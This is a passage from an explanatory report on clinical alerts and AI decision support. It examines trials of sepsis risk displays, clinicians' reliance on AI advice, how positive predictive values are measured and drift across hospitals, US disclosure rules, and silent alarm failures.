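Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, ran a trial with 3,003 infants who weighed under 1,500 grams at birth, in the intensive care units of nine hospitals. Before sepsis becomes obvious, an infant's heart rate often varies less than usual and slows briefly from time to time. A computer used these signs to calculate an index of the infant's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours relative to the average, so an index of 4 meant four times the average risk. The computer recorded the index for every infant, but a separate screen displayed it, with a graph of the past five days, for only a randomly chosen half.

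The researchers taught staff to examine the infant and consider blood tests when the index rose, but the protocol didn't require any action. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, a later article by the investigators, stresses that the display had no alarms or thresholds.

| | Index displayed | Index hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
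| Deaths | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Blood cultures per month for suspected sepsis | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 |

The first row was the trial's main outcome, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08). The difference in deaths was barely significant (P = 0.04), and deaths were one of four secondary outcomes, so this is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline figure. The pattern of deaths fits how the display was meant to work. The display group had 30 fewer deaths, and 25 of that difference came from deaths soon after a first sepsis, although similar numbers of infants in the two groups developed sepsis. Staff presumably noticed or treated the illness sooner.

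They also ordered more tests. Based on these figures, they ordered roughly 15 to 20 extra blood cultures for each death prevented, if the reduction in deaths is real. By the break-even reasoning described earlier, the extra cultures were then well worth doing, even though nearly all of them would have made no difference.

The index is a relative risk. The average risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours was 0.62%, so an index of 4 meant a risk of about 2.5%. Moorman and colleagues consider the relative figure natural and intuitive. Staff might have reacted less if the screen had shown "2.5%" instead of 4, but the trial didn't compare the two formats.

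*Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* describes a later guideline from a hospital in Rotterdam that links the number to an action. Clinicians can consider a blood test for inflammation when an infant's index rises more than two points above its usual level. They take a blood culture and start antibiotics only if that test is positive. If the average risk is similar to that in the trial, a two-point rise adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the daily risk. That is far too little to justify antibiotics, but it may well justify a test that usually gives a result within 90 minutes. The guideline therefore resembles the 1980 account of diagnosis, in which doctors test first when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds.

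The infant trial compared a risk estimate with no estimate, so it can't show whether the number mattered or whether a plain light that came on when the index rose would have worked as well. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for adults on a heart ward and has the same limitation. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (Spaeder, Lee and colleagues) compared the periods before and after staff in a children's intensive care unit received a display of risk scores. Cardiac arrests became less frequent, but not significantly so, and other changes over time could have had the same effect.

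In another trial, anaesthesia clinicians who were supporting operating rooms remotely predicted which patients would have complications after surgery, with or without help from machine-learning models (*Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*). The investigators expected the models to make these predictions more accurate, but *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that they did not.

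These results may be compatible. The infant index summarised thousands of heartbeats that nobody could have analysed by eye, and it kept changing as the infant's condition changed. The anaesthesia clinicians could already read the patient's records, so the models may have given them less new information. A rise in the index may also help an infant by prompting a nurse to look sooner, even if the nurse gets no better at estimating risk.

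### How clinicians use diagnostic advice

More studies have examined diagnostic advice, and their results differ widely. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered, saw advice from an AI system and answered again. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases (487 of 569).

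People who almost never change their minds will score well on the second figure even if they can't recognise bad advice. These dermatologists switched to correct advice in 10% of cases and abandoned correct answers in 14%. Their accuracy still rose by about one percentage point, because they had many more chances to correct a mistake than to make a new one. Across roughly 5,350 decisions, they corrected 139 wrong answers and changed 82 correct answers to wrong ones. If they had followed the AI every time, their accuracy would have risen by about 15 points. That figure depends on how much wrong advice the researchers included, and it gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a needless biopsy.

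*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports that participants accepted 50% of a language model's wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of its correct ones. The participants were 59 self-described registered nurses and nine self-described physicians. Each read 21 invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from the model. Ten of the 21 recommendations were correct.

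The participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with the 52% they would have scored by rejecting every recommendation. They trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. But they accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations, although fewer than half were correct and they learned after each case whether the advice had been right.

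### Citations as a sign of confidence

The advice in those two studies came without a displayed probability that participants could use to tell good advice from bad. Citations can serve a similar purpose, because a doctor may take a supporting source as a sign that an answer is reliable. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 written questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

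Whether they followed the AI was closely related to what they thought of its sources:

| Physician's judgment of the sources | Switched to a correct AI answer | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more likely to follow the AI when they thought a source supported it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk. The figures for the AI's wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, but the difference is very large.

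The physicians had good reason to use this cue. The AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources found support, and on 66% of the others. The citations therefore worked like a likelihood display with two grades. People using such a display will sometimes follow a wrong answer in the top grade, but relying on it can still be worthwhile if that grade is usually right. Among the cases in the table, following every answer that seemed to have support would have corrected 121 mistakes and caused 23, a net gain of 98. The physicians corrected 93 and made 15 new ones, a net gain of 78. They would also have gained by always following the answers without apparent support, because the AI was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements.

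These sums again count all errors as equally serious. They also don't show that the sources caused physicians to follow the AI, because the researchers did not vary the sources at random. A physician who found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately. To test whether the sources had an effect, researchers would have to show the same answer with different sources or none.

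Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and also found mixed results. Explanations or information about uncertainty were prominent in 53 of the studies. Many of these reported that features such as heatmaps, similar cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate. Several found that some formats took more effort to use or led people to rely on the AI too much, because they thought it was more certain than it was.

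### What clinicians say they want

When asked, many clinicians say they would like a number. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviewed six nurses and nine physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at one US health system. Many felt they could act on a figure such as an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours, but they disagreed on how high the chance would have to be. One physician said that a 30% risk of death in hospital might prompt them to start antibiotics, and that a 33% chance of intensive care might make them act sooner.

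In the interviews, clinicians liked the idea of a percentage, and many found the example of 80% useful, but a sepsis alert could seldom give a figure that high. For the model that Dutta and colleagues tested, an accurate alert would usually show something like 11%. Clinicians might find that less persuasive, although it could be a good enough reason to examine the patient.

The clinicians also wanted information they could check, such as trends in temperature, heart rate and laboratory results. They disliked alerts that blocked the screen until someone responded. One clinician, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, admitted that they often dismissed the existing sepsis message just to get it off the screen. A percentage in that message would have made no difference if the clinician closed it without reading it.

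Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. Three-quarters said they would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient, compared with 44% for a critically ill one. This lower trust might lead clinicians to disregard an aid where it could help most. In the infant trial, for example, the reduction in deaths was entirely among infants under 1,000 grams, who were at much higher risk than heavier infants. Of these smaller infants, 13.2% died with the display and 17.6% without it. However, too few heavier infants died to show that the effect differed between the two groups.

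Seven of the 11 people whom Darla and colleagues interviewed preferred recommendations with links to evidence. This preference is reasonable, but in the study by Chanda and colleagues, apparent evidence accompanied physicians' mistaken switches more often than any other factor did. In the survey, 79% of clinicians said that understanding an AI's output increased their trust, and the same share agreed that relying on AI too much could harm patients. Clinicians can hold both views and still follow a wrong answer because its source looks convincing.

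Stated preferences are therefore useful mainly for finding out what clinicians will tolerate. They are a poor guide to which display will improve decisions, yet much of the research depends on them. Of the 57 studies that measured trust in the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

### Do expertise, time pressure and liability explain the differences?

Clinicians can be expected to depend less on an aid than students running simulated chemical plants, because they know more about their patients than the students know about the plants. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less, but the effect was very small. Expertise also can't explain why their dermatologists switched to correct advice in only 10% of cases. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues switched in 64% of cases, although they worked in the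 same specialty and nearly half of those past their training had at least ten years' experience.

The difference in tasks may explain more of this gap. A dermatologist can check an AI's opinion about a photograph against little except the photograph, which they have already judged, whereas a written answer with sources gives them something new to read. If so, the two groups differed much as the students who could check an alarm differed from those who couldn't.

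Expertise may matter more for spotting wrong advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each, two with AI support. When the AI was wrong, the trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. The percentages imply that this contrast comes from only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Trained clinicians did slightly worse when the AI was right (56%) than when it was wrong. With so few decisions, the study can only suggest that trainees are at greater risk from wrong advice.

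Choudhury and colleagues gave some participants 45 seconds per case and others no limit. But the two groups also read different cases, so the researchers did not attribute any difference between them to time, and the study does not show whether hurried clinicians follow advice more or less. The best evidence on workload is still from the chemical-plant experiments, where busy students ignored most of the least accurate alarms. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. If those are left out, participants might have accepted up to 54% of the wrong advice, or rejected as little as 10% of the correct advice.

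Liability could push clinicians toward following a warning or toward relying on their own judgment. A doctor who dismisses a recorded warning of a 12% risk might fear having to defend that decision if the patient dies, but one who follows a wrong recommendation might have to explain why they didn't use their own judgment. Strong and colleagues report that studies often discuss accountability but rarely test its effects. Participants in the vignette and image studies couldn't be sued for their answers, so immediate fear of liability can't explain their responses, although habits formed at work might. On a ward, a displayed probability could also change the legal risk, because it leaves a record of what the clinician knew.

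### Advice compared with alarms

A dermatologist who receives a second opinion is already looking at the patient's skin, but a nurse in the medicine room is thinking about something else when the oximeter sounds. The nurse has to notice the alarm, work out which patient it concerns and decide whether to leave the current task. A probability can help with that decision only if the nurse receives it before walking to the bedside.

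Most of the recent evidence is about advice. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnosis and 20 concerned screening and triage. The results may not apply to alarms. For example, doctors might use a confidence level well when a researcher shows them a case, but never look at it on a busy ward. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* notes that most work on presenting alarms differently has instead tried to make intensive care units quieter.

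*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that pop-up alerts can prompt immediate action but disrupt work and contribute to alarm fatigue. A score on a dashboard doesn't interrupt anyone but is easier to miss. The infant index was this second kind of display, and staff in a neonatal intensive care unit are usually close to the infants and their screens. A similar display might have less effect on a general ward, where nurses spend more of their time out of sight of each patient.

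Some ward nurses prefer checking trends in vital signs to receiving alarms. In *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, surgical-ward nurses assessed patients' trends with the help of an early-warning score. They said in focus groups that alarms would add nothing if everyone checked the trends properly, and that they would want alarms only if these were fully reliable. No alarm with a useful hit rate could be fully reliable, and nurses who check trends once a shift would not catch a patient who stops breathing between checks.

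Alerts that interrupt clinicians can improve outcomes without displaying how reliable they are. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in one group received an AI report and a warning message about patients whose heart tracing suggested a high risk of death, and the trial met its main outcome. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compares patients just above and just below the cut-off for a deterioration alert. These patients are much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the alert and the response it triggers. Among 9,938 patients, the intervention lowered the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4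 percentage points.

Neither study varied how much clinicians knew about the alert's accuracy. The second study also paired the alert with a planned response, so their effects can't be separated. A hospital might gain more by deciding who must see a patient after an alert than by adding a probability to the alert.

Making alarms easier to check may also help. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, tested a wearable aid that let nurses see information about alarms without going to the bedside or a central screen. Sixteen registered nurses, four at a time, worked in a simulated 20-bed hospital unit, where each cared for five simulated patients with and without the aid. The median response time to important alarms was 8.12 minutes without the aid and 3.27 minutes with it.

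McFarlane and colleagues argue that nurses ignore many alarms because finding out what they mean takes too much time and effort. The chemical-plant experiments support this only partly, because longer checks deterred students much less than a heavier workload did. On a ward, though, a check can mean walking to another room, so an aid could save far more than a few seconds.

The sample was small, and three of the researchers worked for companies that make medical monitoring or display products. The main measure was the response to important alarms, which does not show how much time nurses spent on unimportant ones. The aid made existing information easier to reach but did not state how likely each alarm was to be true. The faster responses are therefore evidence that easier checking helps, but they provide little evidence about likelihood displays.

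## Does a stated predictive value stay true from ward to ward and over time?

A hospital that wants to print a PPV beside an alert could use the developer's figure, but that figure comes from other hospitals' patients and perhaps from a different definition of a true alert. Calculating the PPV from the hospital's own alerts is safer, although that figure also has errors and goes out of date.

### Counting true alerts

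Before a surgical ward can calculate the PPV of an alert that predicts deterioration, staff must decide what makes an alert true. They could count an alert as true if the patient is later transferred to intensive care, if a second measurement confirms an abnormal reading, or if someone ought to have acted. The last criterion is closest to what the break-even calculation needs, but it is the hardest to judge.

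Anyone stating a predictive value must also decide how soon the event has to follow the alert. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems, with the cut-off set at each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. They checked whether sepsis followed each score above the cut-off. The positive predictive value was 2% to 4% within four hours, 3% to 5% within 12 hours, and 13% to 26% over the rest of the hospital stay.

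Next, the ward draws a random sample of alerts, and clinicians judge each one. In *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) did this in a ten-bed heart-surgery intensive care unit, but reviewed every alarm instead of a sample. They had programmed the monitors with five new alarms that each combined several measurements, and each day over an 85-day period they went through the previous day's log with the unit's doctor. The alarm for a fast heart rhythm with low blood pressure had a PPV of 81%, while the one for pressure on the heart from fluid or trapped air had a PPV of 4%, so a single PPV for all the new alarms would have misled staff about both.

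Reviewing alarms gives a PPV but not an NPV, because it misses events that set off no alarm. The researchers relied on reports from nurses and junior doctors to find these missed events, and acknowledge that they may have overlooked some.

### When the judges disagree

Clinicians often disagree about which alerts are true. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a system that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. In one case, nobody renewed the order for a thyroid drug when a patient stayed in hospital longer than planned. Fifteen physicians judged 222 of the system's alerts from old records, and three physicians judged each alert.

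Pairs of physicians who judged the same alerts agreed on whether they were useful in 59% to 80% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Disagreement on this scale greatly affects the PPV. If two judges agree on 70% of alerts, the PPV will be 30 percentage points higher when one vote is enough to count an alert as true than when both are required. Hauskrecht and colleagues used the majority vote of three judges, which classified 121 alerts (55%) as useful. Using a majority is sensible, but it hides how many decisions were close.

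Alerts with higher scores were true more often, rising from 25% in the lowest band of scores to 66% in the highest, so a single figure of 55% would have been wrong for both bands. The scores still separated individual alerts poorly. In a random pair of one useful and one useless alert, the useful one would have the higher score only 64% of the time.

The PPV in practice would also have differed from 55%, because the researchers deliberately oversampled high-scoring alerts and patients with several alerts. The physicians found 66 of the 99 top-band alerts useful (67%), and 55 of the other 123 (45%). If only a tenth of the alerts clinicians received were in the top band, the PPV would be about 47%.

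People judging whether an alert was true also need more information than the computer had. One alert recommended continuing heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding. Only the written notes mentioned the bleeding, so someone who checked the alert against the computer's data would probably have called it true.

### How many alerts are enough?

Suppose the ward's judges find that 12 of 80 alerts were true, a PPV of 15%. Another 80 alerts from the same system would probably give a slightly different figure. A common formula for the 95% interval, Wilson's, allows for this:

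[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the observed share (0.15), *n* is the number of alerts (80) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 9% to 24%. Intervals calculated this way will include the system's real PPV in about 95 of every 100 samples.

Whether that is precise enough depends on how much worse a missed event is than a needless response. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the break-even PPV is 5%. The whole interval is above that, so the ward already knows that answering every alert is better than ignoring them all. If a miss is only five times as bad, the break-even PPV is 17%, which is inside the interval, so 80 alerts are too few to tell which is better. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side of 15% would take about 540 alerts.

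The formula assumes the alerts are independent, which they seldom are. In the heart-surgery unit, all 171 true alarms for a fast rhythm with low blood pressure came from ten patients. The formula gives an interval of 75% to 85% for that alarm, but ten different patients could easily have produced a predictive value well outside it.

The same problem could affect the ward's sample. If its 80 alerts came from ten patients with eight alerts each, and alerts from the same patient were moderately alike (a correlation of 0.3), they would provide about as much information as 26 independent alerts. The interval would then run from about 6% to 33%. Sampling a few alerts from each of many patients is therefore better than sampling many alerts from a few patients.

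None of these intervals accounts for disagreement between judges. Adding more alerts makes the count more precise, but it doesn't make judges apply the definition the same way.

### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was less accurate at the University of Michigan than its developer had reported. Researchers there tested it on nearly 40,000 of their own hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They measured the chance that a random patient with sepsis had a higher score than a random patient without it, which would be 50% by guessing. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model gave an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

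Much of the gap came from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores that came after clinicians had already acted. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so it could do well on Epic's test partly by detecting that a doctor had started treatment, when a correct alert would give the doctor no new information.

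University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and all four health systems in the 2026 study had done so. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, version 1's PPV per hospital stay was 7% to 14%, about half of version 2's. But version 2's PPV still varied considerably between health systems.

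| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, as at Michigan. That alone would lower the PPV, yet the PPV was higher at MetroHealth. An estimate based on Michigan's hit rate and false-alarm rate and MetroHealth's own sepsis rate would have been about 6%, but the actual PPV was 20%. The model separated patients with sepsis from the rest more accurately at MetroHealth, perhaps because Michigan's hospital treats more complicated illness. A hospital can't reliably convert another hospital's PPV into its own, so it has to count how many of its own alerts are correct.

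The developer's figures were more accurate for version 2. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own tests of this version gave a PPV of 14% to 20% at the same sensitivity, and they found 20% in their hospitals near Boston. Across Epic's prediction tools, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that outside tests gave lower and more variable results than the company's own. Nearly all of those outside tests were of first versions, but in August 2025 Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model.

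Version 2 gives no dependable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. The PPV doesn't change, but staff who take the absence of an alert in the first hour as a sign that patients don't have sepsis would be relying on a system that can't yet score them dependably.

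### Why a correct figure goes out of date

A PPV can also become wrong at the hospital that measured it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements change.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations, but they had 43% more alerts. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

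The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the data don't show whether the PPV fell. It might even have risen, because the remaining patients were sicker. The nurses' complaints showed that the workload had become too heavy, which could happen even if the PPV stayed the same.

New software or settings can immediately make a stated PPV wrong. The four health systems in the 2026 study replaced version 1 with version 2 without changing anything else about how staff received or handled the alerts. A notice giving the old PPV could have been too low by about half from that day, and people who have heard too low a figure are slow to correct it from experience. Changes to alarm limits and delays can also make a stated PPV wrong. Dong and Yang (2026), in *From perception to response*, reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors on hospital wards and found that many did not fully report such settings.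 Staff who use a PPV from one of these studies may not know which settings produced it.

Changes in clinical practice can raise the PPV without making the alerts better. The sepsis definition most common in research counts patients as infected only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts a cautious doctor to order both can therefore turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small. However, the hospitals were already using version 1, so the effect could have been present before the new model arrived.

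### When a useful alert counts as false

Successful treatment lowers an alert's measured predictive value. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure never falls. Anyone who later compares the prediction with the outcome will record a false alert.

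Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts would lead to an event if nobody responded. Because of the alerts, staff treat 80 patients whom they would not otherwise have treated, and the treatment lowers each one's risk by ten percentage points on average. It prevents eight events and 12 still happen, so the hospital counts a PPV of 12%. The correction is

PPV without treatment = observed PPV + (events prevented because of the alerts ÷ number of alerts),

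which is 12% + 8%, or 20%.

The nurse needs the 20% figure because the break-even calculation depends on what will happen if nobody responds. If the break-even point is 17%, a display showing 12% would give nurses a reason to stop responding, and if they stopped, the eight events would happen again.

The error can be much larger than this. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed PPV was about 65% too low, which would make a real PPV of 20% look like 7%.

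They propose estimating the number of prevented events from how many more patients receive the treatment than before and how much the treatment lowers risk. In their simulations, this recovered the correct PPV. On a real ward, it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, unbiased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can fully test for. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes. The NPV needs no correction as long as the system affects treatment only through its alerts, because patients without an alert then receive the same care as before.

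A simpler approach is to run the system silently before launch, as Dutta and colleagues did. Staff can't react to alerts they don't see, so the PPV reflects ordinary care, although it will become outdated like any other. Hospitals could keep it current by hiding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients. The trial of the infant heart-rate index had a hidden group of this kind, but Ansari and colleagues point out that hiding alerts becomes hard to justify once staff depend on them.

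A high PPV after launch can also be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. For example, if doctors gave less treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients would die, and the predictions would look accurate. A hospital therefore can't judge whether its alert is helping from a change in PPV alone.

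### One figure for the system, another for the patient

Even a correct and current PPV is an average over all of a system's alerts. A calibrated probability is more specific. A display is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients for whom it shows 30% go on to have the event.

Dutta and colleagues treated the sepsis score as a probability, reading a score of 10 as a 10% risk. These predictions differed from the observed risk by an average of about five percentage points, which was larger than the average risk, since only 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

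Calibration alone does not make a display useful. A display that showed the overall rate of 2.9% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help clinicians distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A display could also show 30% for two equally large groups with real risks of 10% and 50% and still be right on average.

An overall PPV can hide differences like these, as it did in the nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied. At one cut-off, the model had a PPV of 11.4% across all nine, but sepsis was about four times as common at the large academic hospitals as at the smallest ones (critical access hospitals). The last column below is an estimate that assumes the same hit rate and false-alarm rate everywhere.

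| Type of hospital | Visits with sepsis | Estimated PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3.9% | 15% |
| Community | 2.3% | 9% |
| Critical access | 0.9% | 4% |

A nurse at a critical access hospital who read "11% of alerts are true" might be overestimating the share of true alerts by a factor of nearly three. The comparison of Michigan with MetroHealth suggests that such estimates can be badly wrong, so each hospital, and preferably each type of ward, would need its own count. But small groups provide few cases. The critical access hospitals had only 102 patients with sepsis in more than five months. A hospital may have to choose between an imprecise figure based on the relevant patients and a more precise one that pools different kinds of patients.

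### Keeping the figure current

Dutta and colleagues found no sign that the model's accuracy changed during their study, but the study lasted less than six months. A hospital could recalculate the PPV at regular intervals and after every change to the software, the cut-off or the treatment that follows an alert. Checks based on few alerts will miss many real changes. If 12 of 80 alerts are true one year and 20 of 80 the next, the PPV appears to have risen from 15% to 25%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of 22.

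*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that US and European authorities urge hospitals and developers to keep monitoring prediction models but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor them.

The notice to staff should at least give the source of the figure. "From March to May, 12 of 80 alerts on this ward were true (likely range 9% to 24%)" is longer than "PPV 15%", but it lets readers see when the figure is old or comes from another ward. The notice should also define what counted as a true alert.

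### What must developers disclose?

A US federal rule that gave clinicians access to information about predictive tools is about to end. The rule is part of the certification programme for electronic health records run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified records to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

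Under this rule, certified software has to provide 31 fields, called source attributes, for information about each predictive tool, including how its developer designed and tested it. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) explains that software developers have to fill in these fields only for tools they supply themselves. The rule gives users access to the information but doesn't require alerts to display it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encourages clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

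ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it removes all the source-attribute requirements and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some provisions following on January 1. ONC presents the rule as a way to cut developers' costs. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked the agency to keep the decision-support requirements.

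According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers may still have duties under customer contracts, laws against discrimination and, for some products, the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. But the certification programme will no longer require them to tell hospitals how they tested a predictive tool. A hospital that wants the developer's PPV, and the definition, time window and cut-off behind it, will need to ask for them in the contract.

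## What happens when the alarm system fails?

Staff can't tell from an alert's PPV whether the alert has stopped working, even if the hospital states the PPV correctly for the right ward and month. They usually discover a false alarm when they check the patient or the record, but a failed alarm gives them no reason to check. If the connection between an oximeter and the nurses' station breaks during the night, a nurse in the medicine room hears no alarm, just as if the patient were breathing normally.

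### Why the PPV doesn't reveal a failure

The detector in the earlier worked example had a PPV of 16% on the ward with a 2% base rate. Suppose a fault blocks either a random half of its alarms or all of them.

| 10,000 cases, 200 events | Working | Half of alarms blocked | All alarms blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| False alarms | 980 | 490 | 0 |
| Missed events | 20 | 110 | 200 |
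| PPV | 16% | 16% | No alarms to count |
| NPV | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98% |
| Chance of an event during silence | 1 in 442 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 50 |

If staff reviewed a sample of alarms while half were missing, they would find the usual PPV, because the fault blocks true and false alarms in the same proportion. They might even welcome having fewer alarms. The NPV falls by only one percentage point, even though the ward misses more than five times as many events. An NPV printed on the display would not change, because the hospital calculated it while the detector was working.

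The failure also changes what the nurse should do. When the detector is working, checking a patient whose alarm is silent is worthwhile only if a missed event is over 440 times as bad as a needless check. When the detector has failed, that threshold drops to about 50 times. A nurse who puts the ratio at 200 should therefore check only if the detector has failed, but has no way of telling whether it has. To use the NPV safely, the nurse also needs some sign that the system is working at that moment.

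### How people lose track of an automated task

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. The researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. At the first level, a nurse with a sleeping surgical patient might notice that the patient is breathing slowly and that the oximeter's pulse wave has gone flat. At the second, the nurse understands that opioids may be slowing the breathing and that the oximeter can't currently measure oxygen. At the third, the nurse anticipates that the patient could get worse without setting off the alarm. A nurse can know the patient's condition well and still not realize that the oximeter has stopped measuring oxygen.

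Handing the monitoring to a machine can weaken this awareness. People check less often, which is partly the purpose of the machine. When they do check, they read a result instead of working it out themselves, which tends to leave them with a poorer grasp of the situation. They may also lose feedback, such as the cold, damp skin a nurse would feel when taking a pulse by hand but would miss when reading the heart rate on a central screen.

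In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task that an expert system could take over to different degrees. When the system failed, people who had worked with more automation tended to know less about the situation and to perform worse on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause. People reported about the same workload regardless of how much automation they had used.

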